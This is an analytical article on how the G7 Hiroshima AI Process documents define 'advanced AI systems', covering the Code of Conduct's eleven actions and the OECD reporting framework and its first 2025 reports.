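# "Advanced AI systems" in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process principles and code of conduct

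## How the G7 defined the scope in 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7 governments' joint work on rules for artificial intelligence. It began in May 2023, when Japan held the group's presidency, and its two best-known documents date from 30 October of that year. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* lists eleven principles, and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns the same eleven headings into more detailed actions. Both documents are voluntary and concern "advanced AI systems". The G7 set no measurable test for what counts as one, so the documents' scope depends on how one reads a few words in their opening paragraphs.

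The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part as a member but is not counted among the seven. The G7 cannot legislate. Its leaders and ministers issue statements, and each government decides whether to act on them at home. Its influence in this field comes mostly from where AI companies are located. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) point out in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that most of the global companies building advanced AI are based in G7 countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did much of the staff work. It is a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies that researches policy and sets standards, many of them non-binding. Its members had adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G7 presented its own texts as an addition to them.

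### From the Hiroshima summit to the December framework

Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, music or other content on request, had been a mass product for only about six months when the leaders met in Hiroshima. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that governments were under pressure to act quickly, that artists were accusing AI companies of taking their work, and that OpenAI's chief executive had told US lawmakers that week that regulation was essential. The G7's digital ministers had agreed on 30 April to start discussing the technology. On 20 May the leaders told them to set up the Hiroshima process by the end of the year. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, summarises the subjects the leaders suggested as governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

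The Code also originated in talks between the European Union and the United States, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *What is the latest on international, EU and UK initiatives*. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) dates the Commission's first announcement of a code to a meeting of the two sides on 31 May.

On 7 September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published ten possible principles and planned the work in two stages. Principles and a code for organisations developing advanced AI would come first, because the ministers thought them urgent. Principles for "all AI actors", a term that covers those who build a model or system (developers), those who put one into use (deployers) and users, would follow by the end of the year. By October the list had an eleventh principle, on training data. In Kyoto on 9 October,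 G7 representatives agreed on a draft for consultation, according to slides by the Japanese communications ministry, *広島AIプロセスの検討状況と今後の進め方* (2023).

Three hurried consultations followed. The Commission opened a survey on 13 October (*International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, 2023). In the United States, the patent office and the State and Commerce departments asked for comments (Jones Day, *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation*, 2023). Japan's consultation ran from 24 October to 5 November (Digital Policy Alert, *International Guiding Principles for Organisations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The leaders published the final text on 30 October, six days before the Japanese consultation closed. Anyone in Japan who commented on the scope after that was responding to a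 sentence the G7 had already settled, though the ministry planned to use the responses for the December text.

That text came on 1 December, when G7 ministers endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework (G7, 2023). The framework has four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, the guiding principles (now in a version for all AI actors), the Code, and a programme of joint projects.

### The draft and the final wording

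The G7's October draft, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, gave guidance to organisations developing and using "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI". Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. On a plain reading, the draft covered all foundation models and all generative AI. A university that trained a small language model for its own researchers would have struggled to argue that it was outside the draft's scope.

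The final text is narrower. It covers "the most advanced AI systems" and, after the word "including", names "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". This wording probably excludes the university. But the G7 then shortened the whole expression to "advanced AI systems", so the word "most" appears only in the opening paragraph and is missing even from the titles. The principles themselves use the same term as the draft.

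The obvious sources do not explain why the G7 made the change. The leaders' statement, *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), gives no reason and refers to "advanced" systems without the "most". The ministers' December statement gives no reason either. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reported that the deal on the Code came together during a trip by the German digital minister to the United States, but that does not explain the wording. The European Commission, which had helped to draft the principles, announced them on 30 October in the old "such as" language. Its press office may have worked from the October copy, but the Commission evidently saw no narrowing that it needed to announce.

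The closest thing to a documented motive for the change in wording comes from SIIA (2023), an American trade association for software and information companies. Its comments objected that the draft left "advanced AI systems" undefined and asked the G7 to adopt the scope of the White House Voluntary Commitments, which leading US companies had begun making in July 2023. The commitments about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the existing industry frontier, which the White House defined by naming models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The G7's final wording moved in the direction SIIA wanted, but without the named models that would have made it usable. This does not show that SIIA's comments caused the change. The drafters softened other passages in the same round, for instance by adding "where technically feasible" to the principle on watermarking, so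 a general wish to ask for less would explain the change just as well.

### What the phrase leaves open

The final wording contains no threshold of computing power or capability, no reference date and no list of models. The G7 also appointed no one to decide doubtful cases, so organisations have to decide for themselves whether their systems are among the most advanced.

"Most advanced" is also a comparison, but the G7 did not say which systems to compare with or when. The British government faced the same problem that week at its AI Safety Summit. Its definition of "frontier AI", as Osborne Clarke quotes it, covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That definition also changes as the field advances, but it at least says to compare a new model with the best ones now available. The G7 phrase could mean the single best system,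 the top five, or everything within a year of the leaders.

The phrase "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" is ambiguous because "most advanced" may modify both nouns or only the first. If it modifies only the first, the scope covers every generative AI system, including novelty image generators on phones. That is hard to reconcile with the start of the sentence, which names the most advanced AI systems, because "including" should introduce members of that class, and novelty image generators are not among them. The narrower reading, in which "most advanced" modifies both nouns, is therefore better, though not certain. The G7's Japanese version, *高度な AIシステムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際指針*, does not resolve the ambiguity. It uses *mottomo kōdo na* ("most advanced") for the AI systems at the start of the sentence and *saisentan* ("cutting-edge") for the foundation models, where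 the English repeats one adjective, but *saisentan* can also modify one noun or both.

The phrase also treats a foundation model as a kind of AI system, which is a less visible difficulty. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. They trace much of the confusion to the OECD's frameworks. They propose that a model is the trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus everything around it, including the interface through which people use it. The distinction matters for a company that rents a leading model and builds a legal assistant on top. The company has developed an AI system, and that system contains one of the most advanced models in the world, but competent lawyers could disagree about whether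 the company is therefore "developing the most advanced AI systems".

### Which organisations the texts concern

It is unclear which roles the documents cover, as well as which systems. In September the ministers referred to organisations "developing, deploying, and using" advanced AI. By October the G7 had dropped "deploying". The final Guiding Principles are for organisations "developing and using" advanced AI, while the Code is only for those "developing" it.

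The G7 also asked organisations to apply the Code throughout the lifecycle, from design and development to deployment and use. The developer must act at each of these stages, so it should test a model before release and keep monitoring for misuse once customers have it. Using the model does not in itself commit customers to the Code.

Some have read the Code as also covering organisations that deploy advanced AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe it as a set of practices for organisations "developing and deploying" advanced AI, and the OECD's 2026 revision of the reporting framework opened it to deployers. One argument for this wider reading relies on the sentence in which the G7 listed the organisations it had in mind as academia, civil society, the private sector and the public sector, "among others". But the list names kinds of entity, not roles, so it doesn't support that reading. A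 public hospital belongs to the public sector whether it trains its own model or buys a chatbot subscription. The Code covers the hospital if it trains one of the most advanced models, but not if it only buys the subscription, because the opening paragraph limits the Code to organisations that develop these systems. "Among others" leaves room for further kinds of entity, such as international organisations, but not for further roles.

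Deployers have a much stronger case for being covered by the Principles than by the Code. The G7 included "using" in the first sentence of the Principles and added that they should apply to all AI actors "when and as applicable". This wording supports guidance such as the Canadian government's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, which aligns its advice for small deployers with the Principles, but it would be a poor reason to tell those firms that they fall under the Code.

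In December, the ministers repeated the eleven principles in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* and asked everyone involved in the life of an advanced AI system to apply them as far as relevant, given their capacity and role. They added "provision" to the stages covered. They also acknowledged that only developers can apply some elements, but did not say which ones. Under a new twelfth principle, AI actors should improve their own and other people's digital literacy, including awareness of risks such as disinformation, and share information about emerging dangers. The accompanying G7 framework adds that people who use open-source advanced AI are not exempt.

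The December principles applied to more people, but still only in connection with advanced AI systems, and the ministers gave no new description of what those systems are. The Code still applied only to developers.

Japanese advisers had seen both problems a few weeks earlier. Japan's Cabinet Office published minutes of the government's AI Strategy Council meeting on 7 November, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). In them, one member observed that the Hiroshima process seemed to aim at quite advanced, high-risk AI while Japan's domestic guidelines dealt with AI more broadly, and asked for clarity about which technology each covered. Another doubted that the roles would stay fixed, because companies were connecting one firm's AI service to another's and passing on the result, so that some had become providers without noticing.

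### Tests that give an answer

Other rule-makers have set a numerical threshold, usually for training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is a crude measure of capability, but developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can often guess it.

On the same day as the G7 leaders' statement, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, an interim threshold until the Commerce Department set another. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence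 Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It counts later fine-tuning towards the total and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These tests give different results for GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and that October it was the obvious example of a leading model. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American ones.

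On that estimate, the executive order did not cover GPT-4 even when it was signed, and it is no longer in force. California's law does not cover the model either. The European presumption does, and will continue to however old the model gets, unless the Commission changes the threshold or OpenAI successfully contests the classification. The Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. These answers are quick to work out, and the only real uncertainty is in the estimate.

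The G7 phrase clearly covered GPT-4 in October 2023. Whether it still does in December 2026 depends on how the phrase is read. If "most advanced" means most advanced at the time of asking, GPT-4 stopped being covered some time ago, because several generations of better models have appeared since. If it means most advanced when the G7 adopted the text, GPT-4 is still covered, but the G7 called both documents living ones, to be revised as the technology changes, which is evidence against a fixed date. If "most advanced" does not limit "generative AI systems" at all, the phrase covers GPT-4 along with every chatbot on the market.

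The first of these is the most natural, but some of the Code's requests apply after release, such as watching for misuse and fixing vulnerabilities. On a strictly relative reading, those requests would oddly lapse when a competitor released something better, even though customers might still be running the old model. A developer covered at release could instead stay covered for that model's whole life. This is sensible and fits the emphasis on the lifecycle, but the G7 did not write it down.

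### The case for an open definition, and against it

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated. The European one covers a 2023 model that is no longer considered advanced, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less compute and stay under any fixed threshold. A phrase like "most advanced" doesn't need to be amended as the technology changes. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think this is probably why the G7 avoided a rigid definition, leaving room for changes in what AI can do and how people deploy it.

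Political differences also made it harder to define the scope by a single number. In the autumn of 2023, the European Union was finishing a binding law, the United States was relying on company promises and an executive order, and Japan's economy minister was telling the AI Strategy Council that he did not want uniform regulation in advance. The G7 wrote into the Principles that jurisdictions could implement them in their own ways. Members would have struggled to agree on a number in five months, and trying to do so might have prevented them from agreeing on any text.

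The case against leaving "advanced AI systems" undefined is that nobody can tell which organisations the Code is meant for. Because the Code is voluntary, the vagueness exposes no company to an unfair penalty, but it does weaken accountability. A developer that stays away can claim the Code was never meant for it, and a firm with a modest product can sign up and take credit for being "advanced". In December 2023 the G7 ministers promised a website listing the organisations that commit to the Code. Without a definition, nobody can check that list against the organisations that should have committed.

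The second argument seems stronger, because the first does not really require what the G7 did. The AI Act sets a numerical threshold but lets the Commission change it and designate models that fall below it. California's legislature told a state agency to review its definitions every year. In 2023 the G7 could have kept its flexible phrase and asked the OECD to publish a dated list of example models each spring, which would have committed no government to anything, but it did not.

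## What the Code asks of developers

Most of the Code's eleven actions repeat the text of the matching principle and add detail. Much of that detail closely follows the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the US companies' voluntary commitments. In November 2026 the OECD still based its reporting questionnaire on the same eleven actions, as Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo explain in *Inside AI risk management* (2026).

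The Code asks developers to follow all the actions in a manner "commensurate to the risks", so they should do more work on systems they judge to be riskier.

### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Under Action 1, the longest, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, using both their own tests and independent outside ones. The only testing method the G7 named is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several points, especially before release. Developers should also document their tests and mitigations, and try to keep the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system traceable.

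The tests should pay attention to seven risk areas:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** whether a system makes them easier to design, acquire or use, including for non-state groups.
- **Offensive cyber capability:** whether a system helps people find and exploit weaknesses in software. The G7 added that such abilities can also serve defence, so a developer may have good reason to keep them.
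- **Health and safety:** what happens when a system uses tools, including whether it can control machinery or interfere with critical infrastructure.
- **Self-replication:** models that copy themselves or train other models.
- **Harm to people and society:** for example discrimination, or breaches of privacy law.
- **Threats to democratic values and human rights:** disinformation is the main example.
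- **Chain reactions:** one event that does considerable damage to a whole city, field of activity or community.

The first five areas come from the White House list. The G7 added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and models that train other models. The last two areas are new, and the chain-reaction item is so vague that a developer would struggle to design a test for it. The list also doesn't name loss of control, and its closest item is self-replication. In October 2026 the G7's digital ministers discussed safety measures in language close to Action 1, and their chair's statement named unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

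The G7 expanded the American list from five areas to seven but weakened the commitment. The US companies undertook to give their five areas "significant attention", while organisations following the Code "commit to devote attention" to the seven "as appropriate". Some latitude is sensible, since the maker of a music generator has no reason to test whether it could help someone make nerve agents. But the developer alone decides what is appropriate, and paying attention to a risk could mean anything from a month of expert testing to a short meeting. The G7 also named no test result that should stop a release. It asked instead that systems not pose "unreasonable risks" and that developers who find a serious problem apply "appropriate mitigation".

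Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and act on what they find. The American commitments were firmer here too, because companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to add AI to their existing bounty programmes. The G7 only encouraged developers "to consider" helping outsiders report problems, and gave bounties as an example.

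### Disclosure and information sharing

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The G7 suggested four kinds of content:

- details of the evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, and for risks to human rights;
- what the system can do, and the limitations that affect where people should use it;
- an assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
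- the results of the red-teaming that tested whether it was ready to leave development.

The report should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the system's output. But the list of contents opens with "for example", so a developer could leave out one of the four items and still claim to have followed the action. The G7 also did not explain what makes a release "significant", which matters for companies that update their models every few weeks.

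Under Action 4, developers should share information about safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The recipients include other companies, governments, civil society and academia. Developers should also join or set up bodies that develop common standards. The action contains no deadline and no definition of an incident. Habuka and Socol de la Osa recommend standard formats for both transparency reports and incident sharing, which would at least let readers compare companies.

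### Governance and security

Under Action 5, developers should write, publish and regularly update policies for managing risk, and train their staff to follow them. The published policies should include privacy policies that cover personal data, users' prompts and the system's output.

Action 6 covers security, and its most specific part concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can often train away its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copy. The G7 therefore asked developers to store and work with weights in a suitably secure environment, to limit who has access, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. It also asked them to have a process for managing vulnerabilities and to review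 their security regularly. The action addresses "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access, so it does not stop a developer from publishing its weights on purpose.

The American commitments included a very similar request. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on those commitments, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% across all the commitments but 17% on model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. A low score does not show that a company protected its weights badly, since it may have good reasons for keeping its security arrangements private, and some of the sixteen hardly develop models at all. But outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept the promise, and they would have the same trouble with Action 6.

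### Provenance, research and standards

Action 7 is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content. Developers should use watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or other records of origin, "where technically feasible". The record should identify the service or model. Developers should also try to build tools that let anyone check whether content came from their system. The White House commitment covered only audio and visual material, but the G7 wrote of content in general, which includes text. The G7 also encouraged labels or disclaimers that let people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

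The next three actions concern a developer's general conduct more than any particular system. Under Action 8, developers should prioritise research on safety and on social harms, such as bias, disinformation and risks to children, and invest in tools to reduce them. Under Action 9, they should prioritise systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", including climate change, health and education, and support digital literacy. Action 10 encourages them to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. A large company with a research department and a charitable programme probably does most of this already, so it would be hard to say what it should do differently because of the Code.

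### Training data and other changes since the draft

Action 11 changed the most. In September 2023 the G7 ministers promised to keep considering copyright and data protection as part of the principles. The G7's October draft included a principle headed "data input controls and audits". Under it, organisations "should commit" to safeguards, particularly before and during training, on personal data, material protected by intellectual property rights, and other data that could give a model harmful capabilities. They should also support appropriate transparency about training datasets.

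The final texts omit the audits and the reference to data that could produce harmful capabilities. That reference was the draft's only passage about keeping dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of a model. The final documents also differ from each other. The Guiding Principles keep the sentence on training-data transparency, but the Code, which is supposed to be more detailed, lists transparency as one of several measures that developers "could" take to manage data quality, alongside privacy-preserving training and testing for leaks of confidential data. The Code restores safeguards for privacy and copyright, but developers are only "encouraged" to adopt them.

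Other, smaller changes loosened some provisions and expanded others. The draft said that a watermark should identify the service "without including user information". The final wording is that it "need not include" such information, so a developer may include it. Governance processes should now cover the whole lifecycle only "where feasible". The G7 also added evaluation reports to the information that developers should share, and datasets to the things they should secure.

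The introduction to the Code also contains a separate list of things that developers should not do at all. The G7 ruled out building or releasing these systems in ways that:

- weaken democratic values;
- do particular harm to people or communities;
- make terrorism easier;
- "promote criminal misuse";
- create serious risks to safety, security and human rights.

The draft had ruled out systems that did these things, and also systems that "violate human rights", an item the G7 dropped. The G7 also changed the ban to cover ways of developing systems rather than the systems themselves. This matters because any capable general-purpose model will help somebody commit fraud. Read literally, the draft's ban on systems that "enable criminal misuse" would have covered every leading model. The Principles still use "enable", but the Code uses "promote", and few companies could be accused of promoting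 such misuse. The Code's version is more workable, but it forbids very little that a reputable company would want to do.

### A count of transparency requirements

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) measured how much disclosure six government texts required as of February 2024. It took a list of 100 things a developer could disclose about a foundation model and marked which ones each text explicitly covered.

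| Text | Data, labour and compute | The model | Distribution and use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (negotiated text) | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 Code of Conduct | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian voluntary code | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The Code did better than the other voluntary texts. Its twelve items include all seven from the White House commitments, plus a description of mitigations, a privacy policy for user data, notice to people that they are dealing with AI, and two kinds of documentation for those who build on the model. The Code's zero in the first column is consistent with what happened to Action 11.

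The totals are rough. One person marked each text, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that voluntary texts are too general to match neatly to narrow items. For example, the Code got no mark for detecting machine-generated content, although Action 7 calls for tools that do this. The count also gives requests and legal duties equal weight, and the executive order required disclosure only to the government.

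### How binding the wording is

The G7 used the language of commitment in only three of the Code's actions: for attention to the seven risk areas and joint work on mitigation (Action 1), for managing vulnerabilities and reviewing security (Action 6), and for research and mitigation tools (Action 8). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI rules, nonetheless describes the Code as containing eleven commitments.

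Even there, "commit" is weaker than it looks. In the White House document, it described what named companies had agreed to do. The G7 reused the verb, but Bommasani and colleagues noted in early 2024 that companies had not acceded to the Code. Anthropic came fairly close. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) quotes the company's November 2023 statement that it supported the Code, which would "inform" its practices.

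Most of the requests in Actions 3 to 6 use "should". All of Action 10 and nearly all of Action 11 use the weaker "are encouraged". The exception in Action 11 is that organisations "should" comply with applicable legal frameworks, which they already have to do. "As appropriate" and its variants can soften any of these verbs. In Action 4 alone, the G7 attached such a phrase to sharing information, adopting common standards and informing public authorities.

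Christodorescu and colleagues think the Code stands out among AI principles for how clearly it assigns responsibilities, while Habuka and Socol de la Osa think a lack of specificity limits its practical use. Both can be right, because the Code names specific subjects, such as self-replication and insider threats, but gives almost no guidance on how much work on each would be enough. For anyone trying to check on a company, that lack of guidance matters more than the list of subjects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that voluntary texts can still acquire legal weight, because parties may refer to them in contracts and courts may consider them in liability cases. The Code's use of "should" would then matter, but a court would still have to decide what was appropriate.

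### A major release under the Code

Suppose a company has trained a large new model that produces text and images, and plans to sell access to it. Before release, the company should keep the model's weights in a secure environment with restricted access (Action 6), test the model against the seven risk areas, and bring in independent testers (Action 1). On release, it should publish a transparency report (Action 3) and mark the model's output as AI-generated (Action 7). It should also have a published risk policy in force (Action 5). After release, it should monitor for misuse (Action 2) and share what it learns about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat its safeguards (Action 4).

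A company that wanted to do the minimum could hire an outside firm for a few days, choose the questions itself and decide that self-replication was not relevant to its product. Its transparency report could be a few pages of summary scores. It could watermark images and declare that reliable text watermarks were not yet technically feasible. An email address for complaints would partly meet Action 2, and membership of an industry forum would partly meet Action 4. Under Action 11, it could train the model not to reveal confidential data and publish nothing about the sources of its training data. For Actions 8 to 10, it could cite its existing research team, a health project and a seat on a standards committee.

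A company still could not honestly claim to follow the Code if it did no outside testing, published no report, had no risk policy or left its weights on an open server. Outsiders would notice a missing report or policy, but they would mostly have to rely on the company's own account of its testing and how it secures its weights.

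## The first public reports in 2025

For more than a year after the G7 published the Code, companies could endorse it without reporting how they followed it. Anthropic endorsed it on 5 November 2023 and added, in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), that the Code could become a baseline for national regulation if enough governments and companies backed it. Inflection AI, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, was more explicit. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* introduces its list of the eleven actions with "we support them all". Most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft in March 2024, and the company never filed a report.

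Governments can show support by joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan set up in May 2024. Most of its members are outside the G7. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 57 countries and one region as members. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, put the total at 66 by mid-March 2026 on its page *Hiroshima AI Process*. A parallel Partners' Community for companies and international bodies grew from 16 members to 38 between February 2025 and March 2026. Membership of both groups is voluntary, and a government can join the Friends Group without asking its companies to do anything.

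In April 2024, two Japanese ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which repeat the Hiroshima principles for firms that deal with advanced AI systems and tell developers of such systems to follow the Code as well. Like the Code, the guidelines are not binding.

### From the Trento declaration to a questionnaire

The G7's digital ministers met in Trento on 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency. In an annex to their declaration, which CAIDP quotes, they called for "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code". The monitoring would cover only organisations that had chosen to commit. They gave the job to the OECD, which drafted a questionnaire and piloted it between 9 July and 6 September. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries took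 part. Some developed advanced AI systems, but others were academic bodies or firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing, so the pilot already included a wider group than the Code addresses.

The OECD (2025) launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025. It named thirteen companies that had promised to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and asked for the first reports by 15 April. It said that companies could provide comparable information about how they manage risk through the framework.

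Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. Each section heading lists the actions in the code that the section relates to, and all eleven appear at least once.

| Section | Questions | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
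| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The questions match the Code less closely than the table suggests. Action 1 lists seven risk areas for developers to watch, but no question mentions weapons, offensive cyber capability or self-replication. A developer could answer all 39 questions without disclosing whether it had tested for any of these three risks. The OECD asked for slightly more information about training data than the G7 had. One question covers the sources of the data and how the organisation obtains its annotation, or data labelling, which companies often buy from outside contractors. The Code does not mention annotation.

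The OECD estimated that the form would take three or four hours.

Under the rules for version 1, an organisation could report only if its home jurisdiction belonged to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group with close ties to the OECD, or adhered to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. The organisation had to answer every question, attest that the answers were accurate and report again at least every twelve months. In return, the OECD would display the organisation's name, logo and report on a website under the "HAIP Brand", named after the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process. The website was roughly what the G7 ministers had promised in December 2023.

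The OECD could delist an organisation for four reasons: it turned out to be ineligible, it let more than a year pass, it ignored a request for further information, or it gave false information or acted out of line with its report. The OECD checked only that the organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links. It did not assess the substance, and it told readers that a listing was neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The fourth reason for delisting could have given the framework some force, but it depended on somebody else noticing that a company was not doing what it had reported, and nobody had that task under the rules.

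### What "advanced" meant in practice

The questionnaire uses the phrase "advanced AI systems" throughout, but neither it nor the eligibility rules define the phrase. Bogen and colleagues write, however, that the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is almost word for word the OECD's general definition of an AI system, and it would include a spam filter because it has no criterion for being advanced.

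That account of the definition comes from Bogen and colleagues, but the OECD's own writing suggests the same. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first reports, refers to a "broad definition of advanced AI" and credits it with allowing small teams as well as frontier developers to take part. Bogen and colleagues also think that the G7's 2023 documents had always included deployers, but they rely on the list of entity types discussed earlier, which is weak support for such a change.

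On 14 April 2025, the day before the deadline, Business at OECD, the main business lobby at the OECD, issued its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). Despite the change, the statement still describes the framework as aimed "specifically" at organisations developing the most advanced AI systems, which is the G7's original wording. Nine days earlier, the OECD had published a report from a preparatory school in South Korea.

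Fayston Preparatory School's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a plan for how schools might govern AI made by others, which had not yet been put into use. Its single author, who wrote mostly in the first person, says they do not train foundation models. Many of the answers nonetheless begin with "Yes". Asked whether the organisation labels or watermarks AI-generated content, the author answered yes because the plan contains a policy requiring it, although the system is "pre-deployment". Asked about bias in training data, the author described review panels and added that no data had yet been collected.

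TELUS Digital, which provides outsourced customer service and AI data work and is part of a Canadian telecoms group, gave more weight to the term "advanced". In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company answered three questions by stating that it "does not deploy Advanced AI systems", and said that three others did not apply to its deployment of AI. In one of these six answers, it said that it clearly labels its own product, Fuel iX, as an AI system, so it sells AI that it does not consider advanced. Under the definition that Bogen and colleagues attribute to the OECD, Fuel iX would count as advanced, and the six questions would apply.

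The remaining answers take up most of 43 pages and mainly concern ordinary IT security. Some read as if an outsider had pieced them together from company documents. TELUS Digital wrote that it "appears to have a comprehensive approach" to risk and that its oversight of AI "may include an AI Ethics Committee or similar body", although it should know whether it has one. The OECD's checks could not catch this problem because the company had answered the question.

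Neither organisation claimed to be developing one of the most advanced AI systems, so neither was among those the G7 had addressed in 2023. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how many developers follow the Code, although these two reports do no harm and it is good for a school to think about these questions.

### Who reported and who did not

Different sources give different totals for 2025, because they counted at different times. The dates on the OECD's list of reports explain the differences.

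| Date in 2025 | Total | New since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 19 | The first group |
| 28 May | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
| 29 December | 25 | Infosys |

The OECD's September paper covers 20 reports, and the analysis by Bogen and colleagues covers 24. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now gives the impression that its paper covered all 25, but five of them did not exist yet.

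All thirteen companies that promised in February to publish reports did so. Twelve had reports on the list by 23 April, and Amazon followed at the end of October.

Of the 24 organisations in the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, nine were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Infosys, the 25th organisation, is Indian. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom reported in 2025, although all three governments had adopted the Code and Italy had presided over the framework's creation. Eighteen of the 24 organisations in the appendix had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

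The reports ran from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, and half were 17 pages or shorter. OpenAI's had 30 pages, Google's 28 and Amazon's 23. Anthropic's had 10, four fewer than the school's. A longer report is not necessarily a better one, and Anthropic publishes a great deal about its models elsewhere, but it would have been hard to compare Anthropic with Microsoft from these two reports alone.

Those five companies were the most important developers to report. Meta, Mistral and xAI did not report, because they did not have to. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists Meta and Mistral among 17 organisations that helped to design the framework, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 went on to report. The vague scope cannot be the excuse, since Meta's and xAI's best models would count as "most advanced"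 under almost any reading.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the best models with downloadable weights, could not have reported because China meets none of the three conditions for eligibility. The same conditions excluded organisations from some countries that had joined the Friends Group. Bogen and colleagues list thirteen: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They are unsure about Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, which might qualify through the European Union's adherence to the OECD recommendation.

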